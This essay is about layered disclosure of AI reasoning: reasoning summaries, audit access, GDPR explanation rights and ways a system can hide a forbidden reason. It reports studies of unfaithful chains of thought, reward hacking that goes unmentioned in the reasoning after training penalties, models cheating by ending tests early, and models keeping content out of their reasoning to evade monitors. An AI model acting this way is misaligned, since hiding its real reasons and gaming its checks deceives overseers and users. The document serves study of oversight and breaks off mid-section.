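# Layered disclosure of AI reasoning to users, auditors and regulators

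## What can be shown behind an AI answer, and to whom

Layered disclosure means showing different readers different amounts of the evidence behind an AI system's outputs. A member of the public may get a short summary and a few links, while a specialist may get the sources and the reasoning steps, and an inspector may get the logs, the model's internals and the company's documents. Disclosure is layered because people need different evidence for different decisions, and because some of the evidence can do harm if everyone has it.

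In a hypothetical case, a tenant moved out of her flat in March, and her landlord has kept the deposit without sending a list of deductions. She asks a chatbot what to do. It replies that the landlord must return the whole deposit because the time for claiming deductions has run out, and it links to a government page on tenancies.

### The records behind one answer

A reply like this takes a few seconds to produce, and there can be a good deal of material behind it:

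- the sources that the system retrieved, which may include a landlords' forum as well as the government page in the link;
- the chain of thought, the text that the model wrote while working towards the answer, which companies often hide from users;
- the tool calls, meaning requests to other programs, such as a web search or a count of the days since she moved out;
- the audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced;
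- the internal activations, the numbers that the model computed on the way to each word;
- the training data, perhaps with an outdated version of the tenancy law in it;
- the company's test results, for instance on how often the model gets housing questions right.

Training data and test results relate to the model as a whole. Everything else on the list is specific to this one reply, and much of it is lost unless someone chose to store it.

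### Four readers

The tenant is a user who has to decide whether to write to her landlord and what to put in the letter. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) write in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that users need explanations to decide whether and how to act, and sometimes to justify having acted. The landlord also counts as a user because the answer affects him, and his interest is in contesting it.

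A housing adviser who checks the AI's reply before the letter goes out is an expert reviewer. The adviser needs to know whether the answer is right for this tenancy, so the useful records are the legal sources, the dates and the steps that connect them.

An auditor is an outside party with non-public access who tests claims about a system or a company, such as a company's claim that its chatbot is reliable on housing law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. A regulator is a public body that has the legal power to demand evidence and must decide whether the company broke a rule and what the consequences should be.

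People do not always keep to one role. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for treating roles as fixed and for confusing what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want detail about single cases without having a developer's training. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own. It is safer to think of four kinds of decision than of four kinds of person, since a tenant who is also a housing lawyer will want the adviser's evidence.

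### Where the idea of layers came from

Engineers faced this problem in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to fields such as medicine and geology. These programs could print a trace of every step. Preece and colleagues recall that developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and that users mostly could not follow them because the steps did not resemble a human specialist's reasoning.

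Neural networks do not offer even that kind of trace. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that the question should be to whom a system is interpretable, and named six roles: creators, operators, executors (who use the output to make decisions), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. They also suggested that a system's owner could set access to explanations by role to protect personal data and intellectual property.

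The same five researchers, this time with Preece as first author, then proposed packing everything into one explanation with three linked layers:

1. Traceability ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right".
2. Justification relates features of the input to the output in terms a person can follow, to show that it "did the right thing".
3. Assurance refers to policies and wider tests, to give confidence that it "does the right thing" in general.

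In the proposal's example, a wildlife camera labels a picture "gorilla". The traceability layer is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the label. The justification layer adds labels showing that those pixels are the animal's features, and the assurance layer adds test images showing that the system does not label humans as gorillas. The proposal depends on the links between the layers, because without them a justification could be made up afterwards. However, it was only a sketch and included no experiment, and there is no agreed way to build the traceability layer for a large language model.

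*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that sets a separate transparency scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five stakeholder groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For the users of a robot, level 1 is a manual, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 answers what-if questions. For investigators, level 2 is a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs, and level 4 adds the reasons for high-level decisions. IEEE (2022) published the final version as Standard 7001-2021, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists chatbots among the systems in the standard's scope.

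The scales are independent, so a company can give investigators an excellent log and users nothing, and still comply with the standard. Preece and colleagues wanted the user's layer to be based on the developer's, but the standard does not require that.

### Kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, which is roughly the tenant's position. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. White-box access is full access to the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations and the architecture. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and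 colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's internal evaluations.

Disclosing more material does not always give auditors better evidence of how a model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design and the training method. An auditor who sees only the data therefore cannot tell how a finished chatbot will behave, for example towards tenants. An auditor who sees only the training procedure cannot tell either, but can sometimes spot a bad choice early. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an audit of the procedure might have caught it sooner.

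Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it produces evidence about the system people actually use. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices.

### Four tests of a record

A record is authentic if it is what the system produced, unaltered. Suppose the tenant loses her claim and complains, and the company sends her the chain of thought. If staff got that text by asking the chatbot her question again, it is not authentic, however sensible it looks. Tomsett and colleagues say that an explanation generated later for examiners should be identical to the one given at the time. They warn that this may take a lot of resources when a model keeps changing.

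A record is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. An authentic log that lists the government page but omits the landlords' forum is incomplete. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured a gap of this kind in 12 reasoning models with public weights by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged it, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, by a keyword count. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap that wide means that someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

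A stated reason is faithful if it actually led to the output. The tenant's chatbot might have settled on "return the deposit" because her question leaned that way, and only then have cited the deadline. The full, unaltered chain of thought would be authentic and complete but would still mislead her adviser. Young used text matching and a panel of language models to judge whether chains of thought acknowledged a hint given to the model. The share that did ranged from 39.7% in one model to 89.9% in another. For sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the share was 53.9%. He also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so no single percentage is very reliable.

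Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could decode the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could find it in the written reasoning. On hard science questions, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the new choice.

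An early decision is not in itself unfaithful, because a model may settle on an answer quickly for the same reason it later writes down. The steering result is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers knew the cause of the change and the text often gave a different one. A question about a legal deadline is probably closer to easy recall than to hard science, and written reasoning seems least informative for easy recall.

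Lists of sources have a similar weakness. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposed specification for linking AI claims to evidence, notes that a retrieval log can show that the system fetched a document but not that the document supported the claim.

Generality is whether a reader's findings about the cases examined hold for the system's other outputs. The adviser may confirm every step of the tenant's answer and learn nothing about the answer the next tenant will get for a different kind of lease. Casper and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of black-box testing, since testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that an explanation should include its scope, for example that salary decided a loan application only while certain other factors stayed within a range.

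A record can pass all four tests even when the answer is wrong. If the model misreads the tenancy law in the same way every time, an authentic, complete and faithful record will document the mistake, but only someone who knows the law will recognize it.

### Reasons for withholding

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat companies and agencies that run decision systems as agents of the public, with interests of their own. These agents can give similar-sounding reasons for secrecy whether it protects something of value or hides bias and careless design. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want each claim of secrecy examined in light of what information would be withheld and from whom.

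Trade secrecy is the most common argument against disclosure. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy is socially useful only to the extent that innovators need it to recoup their investment. The argument for secrecy is weak when an agency built the system itself or when a procurement contract already covered the development costs. It also concerns disclosure to competitors rather than to regulators.

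People who know the criteria for a decision may game them by changing their behaviour to fit, as when a loan applicant learns what lowers a risk score. Cofone and Strandburg hold that disclosure seriously raises this risk only when four conditions are met: the criteria are loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to measure, people can change the features being measured, changing them takes little money or effort, and the change improves the score without improving the person's true eligibility. They concede that a secret, gameable measure is sometimes the best one available to a society. They argue that disclosing error rates and the spread of outcomes across groups carries no such risk, so deployers should publish them, and that strong disparities should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure.

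Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an auditor's test questions can change the model's behaviour on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some evidence from developers.

Withholding some explanations protects other people's privacy. A chatbot that justified its answer by pointing to similar disputes could reveal another tenant's affairs, and Tomsett and colleagues suggest barring some roles from explanations of that type. Strangers could also misuse the record of the AI's reasoning. Young cites safety assessments of DeepSeek-R1 in which the reasoning contained worrying material although the final output looked harmless, and Cen and Alur note that overly broad access can help attackers exploit a system's weaknesses.

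Preece and colleagues caution that detailed explanations may overwhelm people and that plausible ones invite confirmation bias. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations led to over-confidence in a model. These risks are a reason to give the tenant a short account first, but they do little to justify refusing her the rest if she asks.

Copying has become a pressing reason to withhold AI reasoning since chatbots began to write it out. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SecurityBrief UK reported Anthropic's claims that one technique was to ask Claude to "imagine and articulate the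 internal reasoning behind a completed response", and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar extraction attempts against their own models, according to Just Security. All three companies have a commercial interest in making these accusations. Still, the copying they describe used the same access that ordinary users have, so it is a reason to keep the full chain of thought from the tenant, but hardly a reason to keep it from an auditor who reads it under a duty of confidentiality.

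## Reasoning summaries and source links shown to chatbot users

The tenant's chatbot may have written several pages of reasoning before it told her to demand her deposit. How much of it she can read depends on the company behind the chatbot, and company policies have changed several times. OpenAI hid the chain of thought in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it in full in January 2025. The large American developers have since settled on showing summaries.

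### How summaries became the norm

OpenAI's o1 was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning. It named user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as factors in this decision. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That only works if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or please readers. Without that training, the reasoning might contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show users.

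This is a good argument for leaving the reasoning alone during training, but a weaker one for hiding it, since a company could display the text with a warning. Competitive advantage was probably a major reason for hiding it. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, developers who built products on o1 paid for every token of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) but did not receive even the summary that ordinary users saw.

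DeepSeek's R1 then showed its reasoning to everyone. The essay describes this as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western companies, and OpenAI did begin to display more. In *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe giving DeepSeek's and OpenAI's chatbots the same mathematics puzzle in March 2025. DeepSeek's interface showed long working with many second thoughts that began with "Wait" or "But". OpenAI's hid the reasoning until the user clicked, and sometimes then showed only a short summary. The comparison was based on the researchers' personal experience rather than a systematic test.

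Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave developers the full reasoning, as DeepSeek's models did. With the Claude 4 models three months later, Anthropic began to summarize long reasoning, which at that time affected only about 5% of cases. In May 2025, Google also stopped showing developers the raw reasoning of its Gemini models and gave them summaries instead. In August 2026, the developer Ronacher wrote that companies usually hide the reasoning and that models with public weights are the exception.

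An example from Chen and colleagues helps to explain the retreat. Researchers trained an open model on 1,000 questions with carefully chosen reasoning, and it beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit of disclosure, because it allows small, cheap models to reason well. But it also gives a company that has paid to develop a larger model a reason to keep that model's reasoning private.

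### What the companies show now

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer Claude models they have to turn it on. They pay for the full reasoning whether or not they receive a summary. *Thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing but doesn't specify the kind of misuse. Given Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek and others, copying is presumably a large part of it.

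Asking the model directly does not reliably get around the rule. Several newer models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the system labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". The tenant's adviser could still ask the chatbot to justify its advice, but the reply would be a new explanation, not a record of how the chatbot reached its first answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covered models up to GPT-5.5 in June 2026, describes similar rules. OpenAI charges for the raw reasoning but does not expose it, and it provides a summary only when the developer requests one. For the latest models, the developer's organization may have to verify its identity before getting summaries, which the guide says is "to ensure safe deployment".

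With these defaults, the tenant may see no reasoning summary even if the AI company is willing to provide one. If a housing charity built her chatbot on one of these models, the charity would have to request the summary and then decide whether to display it.

Both companies also give developers some information about the reasoning they withhold. OpenAI reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which in one of its examples was 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced. A developer can therefore see that a two-line summary represents a very long text, but cannot tell what the summarizer left out. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer cannot read but must return unchanged so that the model can continue a conversation. In a dispute, a saved copy could perhaps help establish what the model wrote, if Anthropic agreed to decrypt it, but the guide describes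 no such use.

Summaries can also be missing. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described missing summaries for o3 as known and expected, particularly when a request gave the model access to tools. The tenant's question needed a web search and a count of days, so o3 could omit the summary for it. By the time of that reply, OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3.

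Even when a summary is shown, a reader could easily mistake it for the model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's guide, the sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" is written in the first person and mentions wanting to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a plain sentence that doesn't do so. Anthropic's guide says that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurement of how often it does. In mid-2025 the Social Science Research Council essay noted that outsiders had no tools for checking a summary against the full text, and the current rules still don't give them access to that text.

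### A proposal to grade access

Chen and colleagues, who were at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed different access for three groups:

- Academic users would get the raw chain of thought along with data such as the model's confidence scores. In return they would accept ethical review for sensitive subjects, remove personal information and promise not to redistribute the text.
- Business users would get restricted access under paid licences. They could not use the reasoning to reverse-engineer the model, and outside audits, limits on the number of requests and digital watermarks would help to catch violations. Fines could reach 200% of the licence fee.
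- General users would get a short step-by-step account in plain language, with a prominent warning that the model may be wrong. They could switch to a more detailed version.

If the chatbot relied mainly on a landlords' forum but its summary mentioned only the government page, the tenant could not discover this under the proposal. She would have no original to compare with the short and detailed accounts, both of which the developer would have edited. She could notice that an account contradicts the answer or states a false fact, but a misleading summary can be consistent with the answer and factually correct.

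The proposal might even make the problem worse for the tenant. It calls for developers to remove "speculative detours" and redundant loops of reasoning. That would make the text much easier to read, since raw reasoning can be repetitive and sometimes switches between languages. But the passage she most needs, where the reasoning goes back and forth between the forum and the government page, could look like a detour and be removed.

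The charity, as a business user, would be in a slightly better position if its licence included the raw text for its own conversations. The proposal does not promise that, and in one place describes the business grade as "curated insights". The outside audits it proposes for businesses would check whether the charity obeyed the licence, not whether the AI company's summaries were accurate. The Social Science Research Council essay goes further, arguing that companies using AI in critical applications should have the full reasoning and that regulators need decision processes they can audit.

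Academic users are the only group who could reliably detect when a summary leaves out an important source, provided they received both the summary and the raw text for the same answers. With a large random sample, they could estimate how often this happens, which no single user can do. However, they would not normally see the tenant's own conversation, and the ban on redistribution could stop them from publishing the passages that prove their point. That restriction also matters in the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach.

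Chen and colleagues call for regular audits of the text shown to general users, but the standards they mention are clarity and safety. Comparing that text with the raw reasoning would be a small addition to those audits and would do more for the tenant than the warning label. However, the comparison would only show whether the summary matches the chain of thought. If the chain of thought is itself misleading, an accurate summary will be misleading too.

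### Whether the full reasoning is faithful

The best-known test of this, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), planted hints in multiple-choice questions, as Young's later study did. A hint might be a remark that a professor favoured one option, or a note suggesting that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) also reports the Claude result. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this almost every time but, in most of the settings, disclosed it in less than 2% of cases.

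Both models are now old, and Young mostly found higher rates in newer ones. A reasonable objection to the method is that a model can follow a hint without any working, but may have to write out its steps on a hard problem, which makes the text more likely to reveal what it is doing.

A 2025 OpenAI study, reported by Naru News, supports this more favourable view. The researchers looked for cases where a model cheated by ending software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. Reasoning can help someone looking for misconduct even when it is incomplete.

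This protection depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, and that need is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. Recent models were also better at keeping content they were told to omit out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

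A question about a tenancy deadline is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could plausibly answer it without written reasoning, so a chain of thought that did not mention the forum would be poor evidence that the forum had no influence. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the same trend at OpenAI as models improve.

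Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results of a small training run that was not part of any production model:

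| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking in the solutions roughly track the number of hacks, these figures imply that unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by about a tenth. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was improving modestly when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, this was one small run, and the exact rates may not carry over to other models.

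A model's chain of thought may come to hide cheating even without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a set of experiments on open models, used a KL penalty, a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the penalty favoured honest-sounding reasoning because it was closer to what the model had written before.

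These results strengthen OpenAI's original case for not training the reasoning to look good. They also provide a reason to show summaries that is unrelated to trade secrets. If users see the raw reasoning and complain, the company has a motive to train the model to write something more presentable, and monitors may then lose their evidence. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a separate model writes the summary and the reasoning model never receives it, so the company can improve the summaries without training the reasoning to look better. However, users have to trust the summarizer as well as the model.

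### What explanations do to users' judgement

Controlled studies give reasons to doubt that the tenant would be safer if she could read more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

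*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the response came with sources.

The explanations in these studies were supporting text in the answer. Raw chains of thought are longer and messier, and may affect readers differently. Clinicians are also a separate case because they can check a recommendation against their own training. For ordinary users, polished summaries pose a serious problem, because contradictions in the studies' explanations gave people a reason to doubt the wrong answers, and tidying the reasoning is likely to remove them.

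### What a source link lets the user check

Users can check a link, unlike a summary, without having to trust the AI company. The tenant can open the government page, find the deadline and count the days since she moved out. She may discover that the period starts only when a tenant provides a forwarding address, which the chatbot did not mention. She can do this without access to the model, and the landlord can read the same page if he wants to dispute her claim.

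Users have good reason to check source links, because cited sources often fail to support the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people examine responses from four AI search services. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Responses that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so users could not judge the citations by the quality of the writing.

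Later studies also found frequent sourcing failures. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements in medical answers from GPT-4o with web search, and that nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025), journalists assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

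These percentages measure different things and do not form a trend. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But if the failure rate is anywhere near these levels, a link should not reassure the tenant until she has opened it. Links that a user doesn't open may make her more confident in the answer, but they don't otherwise help her.

She can open the link to check whether the source supports the advice, but not to find out why the chatbot gave it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes citations that support a statement from citations the model in fact relied on. In the paper's experiment, the model had not relied on up to 57% of its citations, because it appeared to have attached a suitable document to something it was already going to write. The government page may therefore support the advice even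 if the forum shaped the answer.

A tenant writing to her landlord has a sound basis for her claim if the page the chatbot links to states the rule and the rule fits her case. For her letter, it hardly matters whether the chatbot found that page before or after it reached its answer. The order matters much more to someone judging whether the chatbot will advise the next tenant well, because a chatbot that finds its sources afterwards may be right only when a suitable source happens to exist. Links also help less when the answer depends on a judgement, such as whether a stain counts as normal wear, because no page settles that question for her flat.

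## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The tenant can ignore her chatbot's advice if she doubts it, but someone whose application an automated system has turned down can't ignore the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this requires in a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

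### The credit check

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells such assessments. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the dispute that followed.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, found that the company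 had met its obligation.

CK then challenged the city's decision in court. The Vienna Administrative Court saw clear signs that D&B's information was false, because the score it had shown CK suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court listed the minimum that D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
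- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

### What the company must tell her

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must specify which of her data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complex.

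The Court based this on the purpose of the right. The GDPR generally lets a person contest a fully automated decision, state her point of view and ask for a human to step in, and she can hardly do so without knowing the reasons. A formula alone does not give her those reasons, because she may be unable to tell which part of it led to the refusal. The Court said the same of a detailed description of every step. It suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how much a different value in her data would have changed the result.

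The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of some other calculation would break the law. D&B therefore has to explain why the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" score. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to determine that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU did not include this requirement in its answer. It confirmed only her separate right to check whether her personal data are correct.

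### Where the trade secrets go

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

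The result is two layers of disclosure. The customer gets a short explanation, while the authority or court can see the formula and the other customers' scores. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so D&B's competitors should learn nothing from the second layer.

The ruling leaves a gap between the layers because it requires the authority to decide what CK may see, but not to check the explanation against the formula. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should verify the explanation, but the CJEU did not take up that part of the question. An authority that has both the formula and the explanation could still compare them. A company that sends a simple, false explanation and never mentions trade secrets would not have to send the authority anything under this procedure.

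### Later rulings

National courts have since had to decide how detailed an explanation must be. LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how they affected it and how much weight they carried, although the CJEU had not expressly mentioned weights. The regional court also held that trade secrecy did not prevent such an explanation.

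Credit agencies have also argued that they make no automated decisions. The CJEU had already weakened that argument in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court rejected an agency's denial on this ground. According to a decision that the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published in redacted form, the automated calculation and transmission of a "RiskIndicator" broke both the rule against fully automated decisions and the duty to explain.

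Two Austrian rulings of June 2026 limit what a customer can demand. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's supreme administrative court, held that the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect, not just the possibility of one. Someone who wants to understand her score before she applies for a contract may therefore have no claim. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court also held that the macroeconomic statistics in a scoring formula are not in themselves personal data, and it set aside a finding that a credit bureau should have disclosed them. So a customer could see all the personal data behind her score and still be unable to recalculate it.

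### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

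The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help someone whose application an employee rejected because of an AI score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and CK would probably still rely on the GDPR.

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 is in force, but on the most natural reading it has nothing to apply to until then. Even after that date, the Act will cover an older private system only if its design changes significantly, so some scoring systems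 could stay outside Article 86 for years.

A Bulgarian court has already asked the CJEU whether Article 86 entitles a phone customer to know how his provider automatically generated his bills, according to the official notice of *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed under Article 86.

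### How a system can hide a forbidden reason

Even if D&B now sent CK a short, clear explanation, she would still have to decide whether to believe it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a single explanation from a remote system is not enough to decide this. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason, such as their white shoes.

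An invented phone company illustrates the method. Its software stores each applicant's age and whether they moved house in the past year. The company is allowed to consider the move but not the age.

1. Anna is 62 and moved house in the past year. The real rule is to refuse anyone who has moved and is 60 or over, so the software refuses her.
2. The software then makes up a second rule that ignores age and gives the same result for Anna: refuse anyone who has moved.
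3. The company sends Anna the decision from the real rule and the explanation from the made-up one: "We refused you because you moved in the past year."
4. Anna checks what she can. She did move, and the company did refuse her, so the explanation fits.

The software can make up a new rule for every applicant. This is easy because, for any one person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted facts give the result the company needs.

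The CJEU's suggestion of telling people what would have changed the result would not protect Anna either. The company can truthfully say that it would have accepted her if she had not moved, and leave out that it would also have accepted her if she had been 59. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) call this kind of explanation cherry-picked in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have led to approval, but hides that being a man would have been enough.

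### What comparing decisions can reveal

Anna would learn more if she could see how the company treated other applicants:

| Applicant | Moved in the past year | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 62 | Refused |
| Bernd | Yes | 49 | Accepted |
| Carla | No | 62 | Accepted |

Anna and Bernd are what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two people who are the same in every permitted respect but get different decisions. Only a rule that depends on a forbidden fact can produce such a pair, and every such rule produces at least one, so a single pair is enough to disprove Anna's explanation. Failing to find one proves nothing unless the tester has tried every possible combination of facts.

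These pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive characteristics between customers to see whether the credit decision changed:

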